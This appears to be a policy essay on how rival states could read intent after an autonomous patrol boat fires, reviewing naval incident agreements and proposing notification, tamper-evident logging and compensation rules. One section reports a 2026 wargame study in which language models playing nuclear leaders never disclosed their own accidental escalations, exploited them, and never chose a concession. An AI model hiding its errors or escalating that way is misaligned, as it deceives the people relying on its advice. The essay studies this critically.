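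The gap between voters and politicians might reappear after an attack. Members of the public expected automated systems to make more mistakes than people, so they might readily believe State A if it blamed a malfunction. MPs expected hardly any more mistakes. Schwartz and Horowitz suspect that the MPs trusted a government to test such a system before switching it on. If State B's officials likewise assume that State A tested its boats properly, they may be more suspicious than the public of a claimed malfunction. This is only an inference from answers about nuclear threats, since nobody in these surveys had to interpret an attack that had already happened. The scenario also said that intelligence agencies had confirmed the automatic mode was on, which State B would doubt after a real attack.

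### Accidents between AI models

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) is the study closest to State B's position, although its players were AI models. Three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do and then chose its actual move. The options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time, then each saw what the other had announced and done.

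Payne added accidents to the game. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level move, which could be as mild as announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration, there was a 5% to 15% chance that the game would replace it with a move one to three steps more severe. Only the side that had the accident learned that it was one. The instructions prompted that side to consider telling its opponent, which it could do in a public statement.

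There were 46 accidents in 18 of the 21 games, and no model ever told its opponent that a move had been unintended. Some models treated the accident as an opportunity. After one of its own accidents, GPT-5.2 reasoned that its opponent "may now believe I am willing to escalate unpredictably". According to Payne, opponents took the accidents for deliberate aggression. Two accidents turned limited choices by GPT-5.2 into all-out nuclear war. In one case it had chosen a final warning, and in the other tactical strikes that it described as controlled.

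Payne calls the opponents' reading an example of the fundamental attribution error, the habit of explaining others' actions by their character and overlooking their circumstances. He supports this with quoted passages but doesn't count how often it happened. The models' suspicion was also more reasonable than the label suggests. His figures imply that a model went well beyond its announced move about 105 times. If all 46 accidents were among them, 44% of these surprises were accidental. The true share is probably lower, because some accidents may have affected moves that were milder than announced. Even an opponent that knew these rates would have judged any given surprise more likely deliberate than accidental, and would have been wrong only if it felt certain.

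A model could also mistake deliberate escalation for an accident. Claude often deliberately went further than it had announced, and GPT-5.2 once concluded that Claude either could not foresee how its moves would look or could not reliably control its own escalation. GPT-5.2 lost that game decisively. A government that gave State A the benefit of the doubt after a deliberate attack would make the same mistake.

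The rules of the game may explain the models' silence. Whichever side made the more severe move gained ground, so an accident often helped the side that had it, and admitting the accident would have encouraged the opponent to discount it. The models also had no way to prove a claim. As the earlier calculation showed, an unsupported claim of malfunction persuades a rival only slightly, so a model lost very little by saying nothing. Real governments have sometimes admitted mistakes promptly, but usually to friends, and Payne's games included only enemies.

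People would not necessarily behave like these models. The models could choose from eight concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender, but none chose any of them in any game. At least one side used a nuclear weapon in 95% of the games. CSIS's players, by contrast, spent much of their first round looking for diplomatic ways out, though their crisis was milder. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave 107 national security experts and a set of AI-simulated players the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. Payne reports that the models in that study were significantly more aggressive than the experts and were strongly swayed by changes in the scenario.

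The results may not carry over to newer models either, since newer versions have replaced all three of the models Payne tested. The tested models' behaviour also varied with the kind of game. GPT-5.2 lost every game against the other models when there was no deadline but won 75% of those with one, because it escalated much further as time ran out. A model that looks cautious in one test could therefore behave differently in a slightly altered one, and 21 games are too few to estimate rates with much confidence.

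The study is still a useful warning for any government that lets an AI model advise it in a crisis. A capable model can fail to disclose an accident that it has identified as its own, even when prompted to consider disclosing it. The study is also cheap to repeat. A new version could stop rewarding accidents with territory and let the side that had an accident give its opponent a record that the opponent could check. Researchers could then measure whether the records changed what opponents did next, and run the same test with human players.

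## Which existing agreements help rivals read each other's actions?

Payne's AI models did not disclose their accidents, and the game did not require them to. Governments have sometimes accepted an obligation to disclose theirs. Since the 1960s, rivals have adopted confidence-building measures (agreed practices that help them avoid misreading each other), such as hotlines, notifications and signals between ships. The people who drafted most of these measures assumed that every ship and aircraft had a crew.

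### Reporting an accident

In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on accidental nuclear war, which Russia Matters' *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War* summarises. Each side promised to maintain its safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Each also promised to notify the other immediately of any "accidental, unauthorized or other unexplained incident" that might involve a nuclear detonation, and of unidentified objects on its early warning systems, if there was a risk of war.

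The word "unexplained" helps State B most, because a government has to report such an incident before it knows the cause and so has little time to choose a convenient story. Under a similar rule for patrol boats, State A would have to call State B within minutes of the burst, even if it could say only that it did not know why the boat had fired.

The 1971 duty covers only nuclear incidents, and it depends on the government that has the accident to report it. The false alarm that Stanislav Petrov dismissed in 1983 was a detection of unidentified objects by a warning system, but there is no public record that Moscow told Washington, and outsiders learned of it only in the 1990s. Soviet officials may have reasoned that once Petrov had dismissed the alarm, there was no risk left to report.

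Advance notice is easier to check than an explanation afterwards. In a 1988 agreement, reprinted in Russian Life (2009), the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to tell each other at least 24 hours ahead when and where they would launch a long-range ballistic missile and where it would land. The other side can compare the missile's path with the notice. Nobody can give notice of an accidental launch, but any unannounced launch stands out more because routine ones are announced.

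For conventional forces, the closest equivalent is the Vienna Document, a set of commitments among European and North American states. *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area* (Raynova, 2016) explains that a state worried by another's unusual military activity can ask for an explanation, which it should receive within 48 hours, and can then request a meeting within another 48. A state whose forces are involved in a hazardous incident should also quickly share what information it has with the others. The wording does not distinguish between actions initiated by people and by machines. But states do not always comply. In February 2022, Ukraine asked Russia to explain the troops massing near its border. Ukraine could infer something from Russia's failure to answer, but Russia still invaded within two weeks.

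### Keeping warships apart

In 1967, Soviet and American warships collided in the Sea of Japan on two consecutive days. The collisions did little more than dent the ships, and Griffiths (2010), in *U.S.-China Maritime Confidence Building*, judges that they were probably accidents. But Gerald Ford, then the House Republican leader, suggested that future orders to captains might include the use of weapons. The commander of the Soviet navy replied that it was easy to imagine what would happen if colliding warships started shooting.

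The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, or INCSEA, in 1972. Ships must stay well clear of each other and may not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes. They use agreed signals to announce their actions, such as an aircraft carrier preparing to launch planes. Each navy reports collisions and other incidents to the other through its naval attachés, and the two meet every year to review them. Twelve NATO countries eventually had such an agreement with the Soviet Union, according to the European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union*. The US-Soviet agreement sets no fixed distances, although it created a committee to consider them, so State B's captain could not learn from it that 500 metres was too close.

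An agreement that bans aiming guns at a rival's ships makes aiming a clearer sign of attack if it reduces how often crews do it in harmless encounters. As an invented example, suppose that one encounter in a thousand is the start of a real attack, that an attacker always aims its guns first, and that bored or aggressive crews also aim them in one harmless encounter in twenty. A captain who sees guns swing towards his ship should then put the chance of an attack at about 2%. If the ban cuts harmless aiming to one encounter in a thousand, he should put it at about 50%.

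They also show how uncrewed boats could spoil this signal by turning their guns just to point a camera. A captain relying on the old rules would see an even chance of attack and might fire. Once captains learned that such boats aim at everybody, an aimed gun would again mean almost nothing, even when a boat was about to shoot.

INCSEA's success is harder to measure than its reputation suggests. Pedrozo (2012), in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, reports that incidents fell from 100 to 40 a year within two years, but takes the figures from another article and does not explain what they count. The Naval Historical Foundation's *Incidents at Sea*, a review of a history by David Winkler, says the book lists more than 300 reportable incidents with the Soviet, Russian and Chinese navies since 1972. That is about seven a year up to 2016, so the two counts must use different definitions.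 American naval sources do agree that incidents fell. John Lehman, the navy secretary, said in 1985 that they were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

Relations between the superpowers also improved in the early 1970s, which would have reduced incidents anyway. The 1973 Arab-Israeli war is therefore better evidence. Pedrozo notes that nearly 150 American and Soviet warships crowded into the eastern Mediterranean to support opposite sides without a serious incident between them.

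### What the navies did about breaches

In April 1980, a few months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States counted six violations of the Incidents at Sea (IncSea) agreement in eight days against the USS *Harlan County*, which was watching a Soviet exercise in the Barents Sea. Two more incidents followed. The head of the US Navy considered postponing that year's review of the agreement. According to Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, a Pentagon legal adviser argued against postponing because the review was the place to seek redress for violations. The American delegation flew to Moscow two weeks later and protested the invasion only by declining the lavish outings.

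Lehman said in 1983 that when the Americans raised a pattern of Soviet harassment at these review meetings, "those practices stopped". The US Navy in turn changed how its aircraft joined up with Soviet bombers. According to a U.S. Naval Institute article, a Soviet admiral once admitted that a pilot had broken the agreement and said the pilot would be punished. The hostile cases since 1987 included no such admission. Navies kept the reviews out of the press, so an admiral could concede a mistake without humiliating his government.

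The agreement also helped with deliberate confrontations. In 1988, two Soviet warships bumped two American ships that had sailed through Soviet territorial waters in the Black Sea to assert a right of passage. Griffiths argues that nobody mistook the bump for an attack because both governments had made their positions clear beforehand and the captains could talk to each other during the encounter. Admirals discussed the incident four months later, and a year after that their governments settled the underlying legal dispute.

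These arrangements have weakened. Russian jets made low passes over the USS *Donald Cook* in the Baltic in 2016, and the US and Russian navies skipped their 2020 meeting because of the pandemic. They met in Moscow in May 2021, according to Mccurdy's *U.S., Russia meet to discuss intercepts at air and sea* (2021). There seems to be no public record of a meeting since. In February 2026, the two countries agreed to restore a high-level military channel that had been suspended since autumn 2021, according to gCaptain's *US and Russia Reestablish Military Hotline After 3 Years of Silence* (2026).

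### Strays and jamming

The 1989 Agreement on the Prevention of Dangerous Military Activities, again between Washington and Moscow, deals with two of the five explanations for the burst. It forbids interference with the other side's command and control networks. If State B's jamming had cut the boat's radio link, State A could report the interference, and State B would have to stop once it found that it was the cause. The clause is less useful if a third party did the jamming, because State B could only deny responsibility, as it might also do if it were responsible.

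It also covers forces that enter the other side's territory by mistake. The two sides must keep trying to talk. The intruders follow instructions and either leave or go to a designated place, where their hosts look after them and let them call their embassy. According to Raynova's summary, this applies even when the hosts do not know why the intruders came. This is a sensible way to handle doubt about intent, since nobody has to settle it before acting.

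But the procedure relies on talking to a crew. A Gerbera drone over Poland cannot follow instructions to land at an airfield, and it has no crew for Poland to look after. Raynova lists similar agreements that Russia has with Canada, Greece and the Czech Republic, but none with Poland. There is also little public evidence of how often anyone has used the agreement, so its record is hard to judge.

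### The Pacific rules

The United States and China agreed in 1998 to hold annual talks on maritime safety, but the agreement left out the signalling system that had helped American and Soviet captains. In April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane near Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the American crew for eleven days. Griffiths finds that the agreement apparently did nothing to prevent or resolve the incident. The two sides discussed the collision under the agreement that September, at a special meeting in Guam.

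In April 2014, 21 Pacific navies meeting in Qingdao, China, endorsed the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea (CUES). The non-binding code gives ships that meet unexpectedly a common set of signals and lists manoeuvres to avoid. That November, the American and Chinese defence ministries signed a memorandum that adopted the CUES signals and discouraged crews from aiming guns or fire-control radars at each other. They added rules for encounters between aircraft in September 2015.

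The United States counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of its aircraft between 2021 and 2023, more than in the previous decade, according to the Air Force Safety Center's *U.S., Chinese military officials resume talks on operational safety*. This is only the American count. The admiral nominated to lead US forces in the Pacific thought that China had ordered its crews to be more aggressive. If that is right, the agreed rules made it easier to see that the flying was deliberate, but did not restrain it. China also claims powers over waters that the United States treats as international, so Chinese officials regard some flights as trespassing that American pilots consider lawful.

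China has also cut contact when relations soured. It suspended the maritime talks and other military channels in 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. In February 2023, the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country. China said it was a civilian airship that the wind had blown off course. The Pentagon asked for a call between the defence ministers the same day, and China refused. The two militaries did not discuss an uncrewed craft that its owner said had strayed, which is the kind of case such a channel exists for. Defense News' *US restarts third set of military-to-military talks with China* (2024) reports that talks on maritime safety resumed only in April 2024.

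*Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, suggests that China treats military links as a reward for better American behaviour. The Soviet navy kept meeting the Americans under the Incidents at Sea Agreement (INCSEA) during the Soviet war in Afghanistan, and it was the United States that delayed the review for six months in 1985, after a Soviet sentry killed an American officer in East Germany. One possible reason for the difference is that INCSEA binds the two governments, whereas the 1998 and 2014 arrangements with China bind only defence ministries, whose leaders can order them to stop taking part.

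### Does a boat without a crew count?

| Agreement | Does it cover uncrewed craft? | Could software use its signals? |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear accidents, 1971 | Yes, if a nuclear weapon is involved | Governments do the notifying |
| INCSEA, 1972 | Aircraft no, vessels doubtful | Yes, for coded signals |
| Dangerous military activities, 1989 | Doubtful, since it refers to personnel | Partly, because much depends on conversation |
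| CUES, 2014 | It mentions aircraft; vessels doubtful | Yes, for coded signals |
| US-China rules, 2014 and 2015 | Vessels need an amendment, according to CNAS | Yes, the same signals as CUES |

INCSEA defines aircraft as manned, so it did not protect the American Reaper that a Russian fighter struck over the Black Sea in 2023, although CNAS doubts that any such agreement would have stopped a pilot who meant to interfere. For vessels, the problem is whether they count as warships, which under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea need national markings, a commissioned officer in command and a crew under military discipline. CIMSEC's *Unmanned Maritime Systems and Warships* examines each condition, and the crew requirement is the obvious difficulty for State A's boat.

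Governments and lawyers disagree about whether an uncrewed vessel is a warship. The US Navy's legal handbook treats uncrewed vessels as warships, which gives them immunity from other states' interference. *The US is Trying to Unilaterally Shape the International Rules*, from the Chinese research group SCSPI, calls this an egregious attempt to make law alone. *From technology to law* argues that the crew is what separates a warship from a weapon. If that view prevails, State A could argue that its boat is equipment and that rules for ships do not bind it. INCSEA-style agreements do not fully cover State B's cutter, because they apply between navies and the cutter belongs to a coastguard, though a 1973 protocol does forbid simulated attacks on non-military ships. The ordinary collision regulations have neither gap, since they bind every vessel at sea.

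Software could handle the signals quite easily. The International Code of Signals gives each combination of flags or letters a fixed meaning, so a boat needs only a list to send or look up a message, which is much simpler than recognising a rescue. Speech recognition could cover spoken calls, or the boat could relay them to the operator ashore. The 1989 agreement names the frequencies on which ships should call each other. If State A's boat had been listening on one of them, the cutter could have announced that it was heading for a capsized fishing boat.

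The signals' limited vocabulary is the larger obstacle. Coded signals describe manoeuvres, such as a turn or an aircraft launch, and captains had no reason to announce whether they were controlling their own ships. The closest signal is "not under command", two red lights or two black balls, which a ship shows when it cannot manoeuvre as the rules require. A boat that had lost its link could show it, but the cutter's crew would still not know whether the gun was active. In 2024, CNAS still listed a way to indicate loss of control among the things states had yet to create.

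CNAS also notes that outsiders can observe an uncrewed craft's position, speed, lights, radio broadcasts and some of its weapons, but not whether anybody is controlling it or what rules of engagement it carries. INCSEA and its successors all regulate observable behaviour, so navies could tell when somebody had broken them. State B could use these agreements to protest that the boat had aimed at its cutter, but for little else.

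New rules for civilian ships will not soon make it easier for rivals to read each other's actions. In May 2026, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, adopted a safety code for autonomous ships, which took effect on 1 July. MarineLink's *IMO Outlines Plans for Binding Rules for Autonomous Ships* reports that the code applies to cargo ships and is voluntary, with a mandatory version due to enter into force in 2032. The master keeps overall responsibility even when ashore. The NUS Centre for International Law's *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* describes a tension between requiring human oversight and defining an autonomous ship as one that performs functions without it. For State A's navy, the code mostly matters as a sign that more of the vessels crossing its boat's path will have nobody on the bridge to hear a warning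 shot.

### What the United States and China have said about military AI

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published the statement. Neither can verify the other's compliance, but the statement affects how others would interpret a nuclear strike, because a government that has said people make this decision would find it harder to blame a machine afterwards.

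At a summit in Washington in September 2026, the two countries set up a dialogue on AI and agreed to create a channel for incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which match except that the White House uses "SI", for "super intelligence", where the Chinese text has "AI". Neither government has defined an incident, explained how the channel would operate or named the agency that would use it, according to VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng*. Trump said that he and Xi had not spent much time on AI and had talked mostly about what to call it.

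It is unclear whether the planned US-China channel for AI incidents would carry a message about an armed boat. VietNamNet lists malfunctioning autonomous systems among the worries that led Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, to propose incident notifications before the summit. The experts in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* mostly discussed other kinds of incident. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, expected the typical trigger to be an AI agent breaking into websites in the other country. He said that both governments would first have to make their own companies report such incidents, and then agree on how serious one must be before they pass it on. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution divided possible incidents into accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks using AI, which leaves out a deployed weapon that fires by mistake.

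A military would not need company reporting rules to learn that its own boat had fired, so in that respect the channel could work sooner for weapons than for chatbots. But a navy's report would reveal how its weapons fail. Triolo thought the channel's survival in a crisis would depend on how well it protected sensitive information. China's record of suspending military contacts is another reason for doubt, though a channel outside the defence ministries might be unaffected by the next suspension.

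Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes a narrower statement from the same interview, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". No written statement released after the talks recorded the agreement. China's state news agency, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), said that Xi had urged the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control", which does not mention military decisions.

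TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that the governments have yet to decide which operations are "major" and how much human participation is enough. A single burst from a patrol boat would not ordinarily count as a major operation, and a commander who loaded the firing rule months earlier was, in a sense, involved. If such a burst from an American boat hit a Chinese cutter, Washington could say that it had kept its word, and Beijing would have no agreed text to cite in dispute.

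## What would a shared framework for signalling intent need to contain?

Researchers have drafted parts of the agreement that State A and State B lack. Most of these drafts focus on how autonomous craft should behave when they meet, and few deal with the hours after one has fired, when State B has to decide what the burst meant.

### Published proposals

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" in a paper for CNAS (2021). They modelled it on INCSEA and on prize law, the old wartime rules on which ships a warship or privateer could attack or seize. Those rules mattered because captains largely had to act on their own. Governments would agree on how autonomous craft should behave, tell each other about deployments in disputed areas, and consult through military channels, perhaps with a hotline for incidents under way. The rules would cover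 only behaviour that a rival can observe. Horowitz and Scharre also suggested marking craft to show how autonomous they are and keeping them out of some areas. They offered these ideas as a starting point for research. Their outline of the agreement does not include records of what a machine did, compensation, or a pause before the other side responds.

Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a $100,000 grant to CNAS to explore whether such an agreement was feasible. At the end of one workshop, a participant said that people had probably spent more hours on confidence-building measures for autonomous systems that day than in all the time before.

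In *Uncrewed but Confident* (CNAS, 2024), Thomas Shugart, a retired American submarine officer, proposes a version of such a framework for the United States and China. The United States would first declare that its uncrewed craft will follow the existing rules for encounters. It would then ask China to extend the two countries' agreements to such craft, and later negotiate terms such as common radio frequencies and a ban on blinding each other's sensors. Either side could suspend nearly all of these measures at any time. The report also proposes a message for when a craft has "gone rogue". That would help if State A lost control of its boat, but not if the boat fired on a rescuer while working as its commanders had set it up.

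Horowitz returned to the idea in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026). He concedes that it is hard to show that a software failure was accidental, and expects an agreement to work best in peacetime. Russia Matters' *Ground Rules for the Age of AI Warfare* says the time is right because military AI is maturing but its eventual form is not yet settled.

The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) started from what states have already agreed in other fields. Puscas (2023), in *AI and International Security*, mapped the ways AI could cause miscalculation and escalation, and deliberately left remedies for later. UNIDIR's *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sorted measures for cyberspace, outer space and biological weapons into transparency, cooperation and constraint. It also passes on useful advice from a UN expert group on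 outer space, that states should settle who carries out each measure, what they do, why, when, and how others can confirm it. The paper gives negotiators material to work with but does not design a procedure for incidents. According to UNIDIR (2026), the UN Secretary-General has asked his advisory board to study confidence-building measures during 2026 and 2027, so official proposals may follow.

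State B also has to believe that State A will keep its promises. A 2023 study by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four kinds of cost that can make promises about AI credible. Two are Fearon's tied hands and sunk costs. The third is instalment costs, which a state commits to bearing over time, such as continuing verification. The fourth is reducible costs, which a state bears upfront but can recover depending on how it acts, such as the cost of building more interpretable models.

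Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, apply the same four to the much larger problem of how the United States could assure rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They add "foreclosure guarantees", steps that make a promise difficult or impossible to break. They also warn that a state's intentions can change when its officials do. In the strait, if State A's admiral promises that the patrol boats will not fire first, the next admiral may load a different rule into them. A gun that cannot physically fire without a code from an officer ashore would bind both admirals, but State B would need some way to inspect it, and the boat would no longer be an autonomous weapon.

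### Nine components

The table lists what a framework for the strait would need. "Synthesis" marks whatever combines older precedents and goes beyond the published proposals.

| Component | What goes wrong without it | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Scope set by capability | State A says the boat was under remote control, so no rule applied | Geneva definition; applying it to incidents is synthesis |
| Declaration of delegated actions, places and times | State B does not know what the boats may do | Horowitz and Scharre; the list of actions is synthesis |
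| Marking or broadcasting of autonomous status | Captains look for a human intention behind every manoeuvre | Horowitz and Scharre |
| Warnings and manoeuvres that people and software can read | The boat treats a rescue as an attack | CNAS; the rescue signal and shared tests are synthesis |
| Default behaviour after a lost link or unclear contact | The boat keeps applying a rule that no longer fits | Leys; the rule for unclear contacts is synthesis |
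| Notification with fixed contents and a deadline | State B takes silence for intent | The 1971 nuclear accidents agreement; contents and deadline are synthesis |
| Tamper-evident logs and a joint inquiry | State A's explanation is only a claim | Leys for recording; sealing and inquiry are synthesis |
| Payment without proof of fault | State A fears that making amends will look like a confession | Crootof's war torts |
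| Agreed pause before a response | State B acts before it knows what happened | Synthesis |

### Before the boat sails

The agreement should cover any armed craft that can fire without an order, whatever mode it is in. The chair of the Geneva talks read the definition there the same way. State B could then demand an explanation without first establishing who was in control. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that autonomy now also lies in the software that combines sensor feeds and selects targets, so the agreement should also cover a remote-controlled boat that fires on the command of a program ashore.

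The duties can differ between weapons, which would help answer navies' objection that the framework covers much of what they own, including the close-in guns that shoot down missiles. A gun that fires only at incoming missiles is unlikely to be misread, so it needs no declaration, but its owner should still report any hit on another country's aircraft. Negotiators would have to define these exceptions precisely. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) lists clarity about the restraint states want as one condition for such agreements to work.

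State A would also declare which actions its boats may start on their own, in which waters and until what date. It might say that until the end of March, its boats in a given area may warn and follow vessels, but may fire only after being fired on. Notices of missile launches set a precedent for such declarations. Horowitz and Scharre think a country could even do this alone, by announcing that its autonomous ships will shoot back if attacked. If every country did so and none let its machines fire first, the result could be stable. They compare such an announcement to telling other drivers that you will keep to the right and suggesting that they do the same.

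The declaration would also help State B after a shot. If State A has said that no boat may fire first, the declared rule cannot explain a burst at a cutter that had not fired. The remaining explanations are an order, a fault, interference or a false declaration.

Smugglers would also read the declaration, but State A can limit what they learn by asking vessels to stay a kilometre away while keeping secret the distance at which a boat actually reacts. The dispute over who owns the strait is a harder problem, because State B might refuse to acknowledge notices about waters it claims. Horowitz and Scharre see the same problem with areas closed to autonomous craft, since the riskiest places are those where governments disagree about ownership. A clause saying that notices do not affect territorial claims would help. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 contains a similar clause for Antarctica.

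### On the water

A light or radio broadcast could show that a boat's gun is able to fire without an order. Militaries already use similar signals, such as when a fighter pilot tips a wing to show an opponent the missiles beneath it, an example Horowitz and Scharre give. But the pilot is showing actual missiles, whereas a state can switch on a light whatever the gun's software is doing. Horowitz and Scharre add that "levels of autonomy" are hard to define, that operators have misunderstood their own systems, and that a signal people trust but misread may be worse than none.

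A mark with only two settings, "may fire without an order" and "may not", would avoid some of the confusion, and an inquiry could later compare it with the boat's log. But a navy that wants to frighten intruders would still mark every boat as autonomous, and captains would then learn nothing from the mark. Of the nine components, State A and State B could drop this one with the least loss.

Signals from ships to machines matter more than signals in the other direction. The International Code of Signals already has a message meaning that a ship is proceeding to another's assistance, but it is addressed to the vessel in trouble, and nobody has agreed what an armed uncrewed boat should do on receiving it. Under the framework, the boat would disarm its gun and alert the operator ashore. Shugart points out that the 2014 memorandum between the United States and China tells commanders to avoid shining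 lights or lasers at people on the other side's ships, but gives no guidance on blinding an uncrewed boat's sensors or jamming its control link. Shugart also notes that uncrewed craft may lack radios for the usual frequencies.

An attacker could send the rescue signal falsely. Horowitz and Scharre would like rules that a state would lose by breaking, and cite the wartime ban on perfidy, which covers tricks such as pretending to surrender. An army that fakes surrenders gives its enemy reason to ignore its real ones. State B's coastguard would have a similar reason not to fake rescues. This would not deter a smuggler, but a false signal would gain him only a delay while the operator looked at the video.

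Since the navies will not test their software together, they could agree on a set of recorded encounters and the correct response to each, and each navy could run its own software on the set. State A would then learn in testing, rather than at sea, that its boat's software misclassifies a wide turn as an attack.

Leys proposes two safeguards for machines that lose contact with their commanders. The first is a radio link that is too weak for steering but could still tell a machine whether the two countries are at war. The second is a timer that returns the machine to a defensive setting after a set period, perhaps 72 hours, without confirmation that fighting continues. The safeguards are meant for cases like the Battle of New Orleans, which British and American troops fought in 1815 because they had not heard that their governments had signed a peace treaty.

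On a peacetime patrol, the timer should run for about a minute. Once the link drops, the boat should disarm its gun, show an agreed signal and go home. If it cannot tell what a contact is, it should hold its fire and ask the operator. State B could exploit this by jamming the link to disarm the whole patrol. Leys accepts a similar risk because a machine breaks no law by wrongly holding its fire, but may break the law by wrongly firing. State A would lose control of some water for an evening, but it could send a crewed ship.

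### After a shot

Within an hour of any shot, State A would report to a named officer in State B which craft fired, when and where, whether its record shows an order, and whether other craft with the same software are still armed. State A would mark anything it did not know as unknown. A fuller account would follow within 48 hours, the time the Vienna Document allows for explanations.

The 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents already requires governments to report before they know the cause. UNIDIR lists further precedents. A UN expert group on outer space recommended notices of uncontrolled re-entries and of manoeuvres that might endanger other spacecraft. In cyber security, states have discussed contact points at technical, policy and diplomatic levels, and exercises in using a shared directory of them.

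First reports are often wrong, and a wrong report damages trust. The American account of Iran Air 655 was wrong about what the airliner had been doing, which was the justification for shooting it down. But State A's list would contain no justification, only facts that it can read off its own systems. State B could partly check the most urgent item by seeing whether the other boats were leaving.

State A would pay for the damage to the cutter and the harm to its crew whether or not anybody was at fault. Space law already works similarly, since a 1972 convention requires a state that launches an object to pay for the damage it does on the ground. The Soviet Union paid Canada C$3 million after one of its nuclear-powered satellites scattered debris over the Canadian north in 1978. A government that intended the damage could also pay, so neither side should treat a payment as evidence about intent.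 The duty to pay would also give State A's navy a financial reason to test its boats. A rich state might still treat the payments as a fee for harassing its neighbour, so paying should not release State A from its other duties, such as disarming the boats.

Finally, State B would promise that for 24 hours after a first shot it would use force only against craft that still threatened its ships. The promise would hold only if State A had sent its notice on time and disarmed its other boats, and it would end if there were a second shot. The nearest precedents are the treaties that the American secretary of state William Jennings Bryan signed with about thirty countries in 1913 and 1914. The parties agreed not to start a war until a commission had investigated their dispute, which could take a year, longer than any government would wait after a shooting.

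A surprise attacker could take advantage of even a one-day pause. CNAS argues that in naval warfare with missiles, the side that attacks effectively first usually wins, so two fleets within range of each other would be unwilling to wait. The pause is better suited to a dispute over a single boat. State B could still disperse its ships, raise its alert level and call its allies during the pause, which would end if State A sent landing craft towards an island.

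### What a log can prove

Nuclear weapons inspectors can rely on physical measurements. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors told a banned Soviet missile apart from an allowed one that looked identical from the outside, by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off. According to the paper, nothing comparable exists for AI, because researchers cannot yet examine a neural network and establish conclusively what it will do.

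It is easier for State B to establish whether anybody ordered the burst, because a recorder can log an order. Leys proposes such recorders for autonomous weapons, by analogy with the flight recorders that have helped investigators understand crashes involving autopilots. To convince State B, however, State A also has to show that it did not alter the record afterwards.

Cryptography offers a fairly simple way to do that. A hash function turns any file into a short number, a kind of fingerprint, which changes completely if anyone alters a single character of the file. Every second, the recorder would add an entry with the sensor readings, the rule in force and any order, signed with the officer's own digital key. Each entry would also contain the fingerprint of the one before, so changing one entry would change the fingerprints in all the later ones. State A could still recompute the whole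 chain after the burst, so the boat would broadcast its latest fingerprint every minute for State B to store. The fingerprints reveal nothing about the entries, but any log State A produced later would have to match them.

State A would deposit a fingerprint of the firing rule in the same way before each patrol. It would first add a long random number to the file. Otherwise State B could compute the fingerprint for every possible firing distance up to five kilometres and see which one matched.

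With these records, an inquiry could establish which rule the boat carried, what its sensors recorded and whether a signed order had arrived. It would learn more by comparing them with State B's evidence, which neither state can do alone. If the boat's log shows the cutter at 300 metres and the cutter's own track shows it at a kilometre, the boat's radar was faulty or somebody deceived it. If the two distances agree, the rule worked as written.

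Such an inquiry has a good precedent. In October 1904, Russian warships passing through the North Sea mistook British fishing boats for Japanese torpedo boats and fired on them, killing two fishermen. Britain and Russia came close to war but agreed to let a commission of admirals from five countries investigate. It found that there had been no torpedo boats, and Russia paid compensation.

The log is weaker evidence of human control. It can show that an alert stayed on the operator's screen for twelve seconds and that she did not press the stop button, but not that she understood the alert, which Article 36's standard would require. Older entries would help. If an operator had accepted all of the machine's last 400 proposals, an inquiry could reasonably doubt that she was judging any of them. A neural network's log is also hard to interpret. It might show that the software rated the cutter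 hostile with 93% confidence, but not why. Leys assumes only that such data would be of some use.

State A could cheat in several ways.

- It could run a second wire to the gun that bypasses the recorder. Inspectors could look for such a wire on a few boats picked at random, which is at least a physical check, though State A might keep one special boat out of their sight.
- It could deposit ten rules and later reveal the most convenient. Allowing one deposit for each boat and patrol would prevent that.
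- It could say that the recorder sank with the boat. If boats send their data ashore before firing, as Leys proposes, a missing log should earn State A no benefit of the doubt.
- It could stage an accident. If commanders know that State B's cutters race through the strait every Friday, they can load a careless rule on Thursday. The log would be complete and genuine, and it would show no order.

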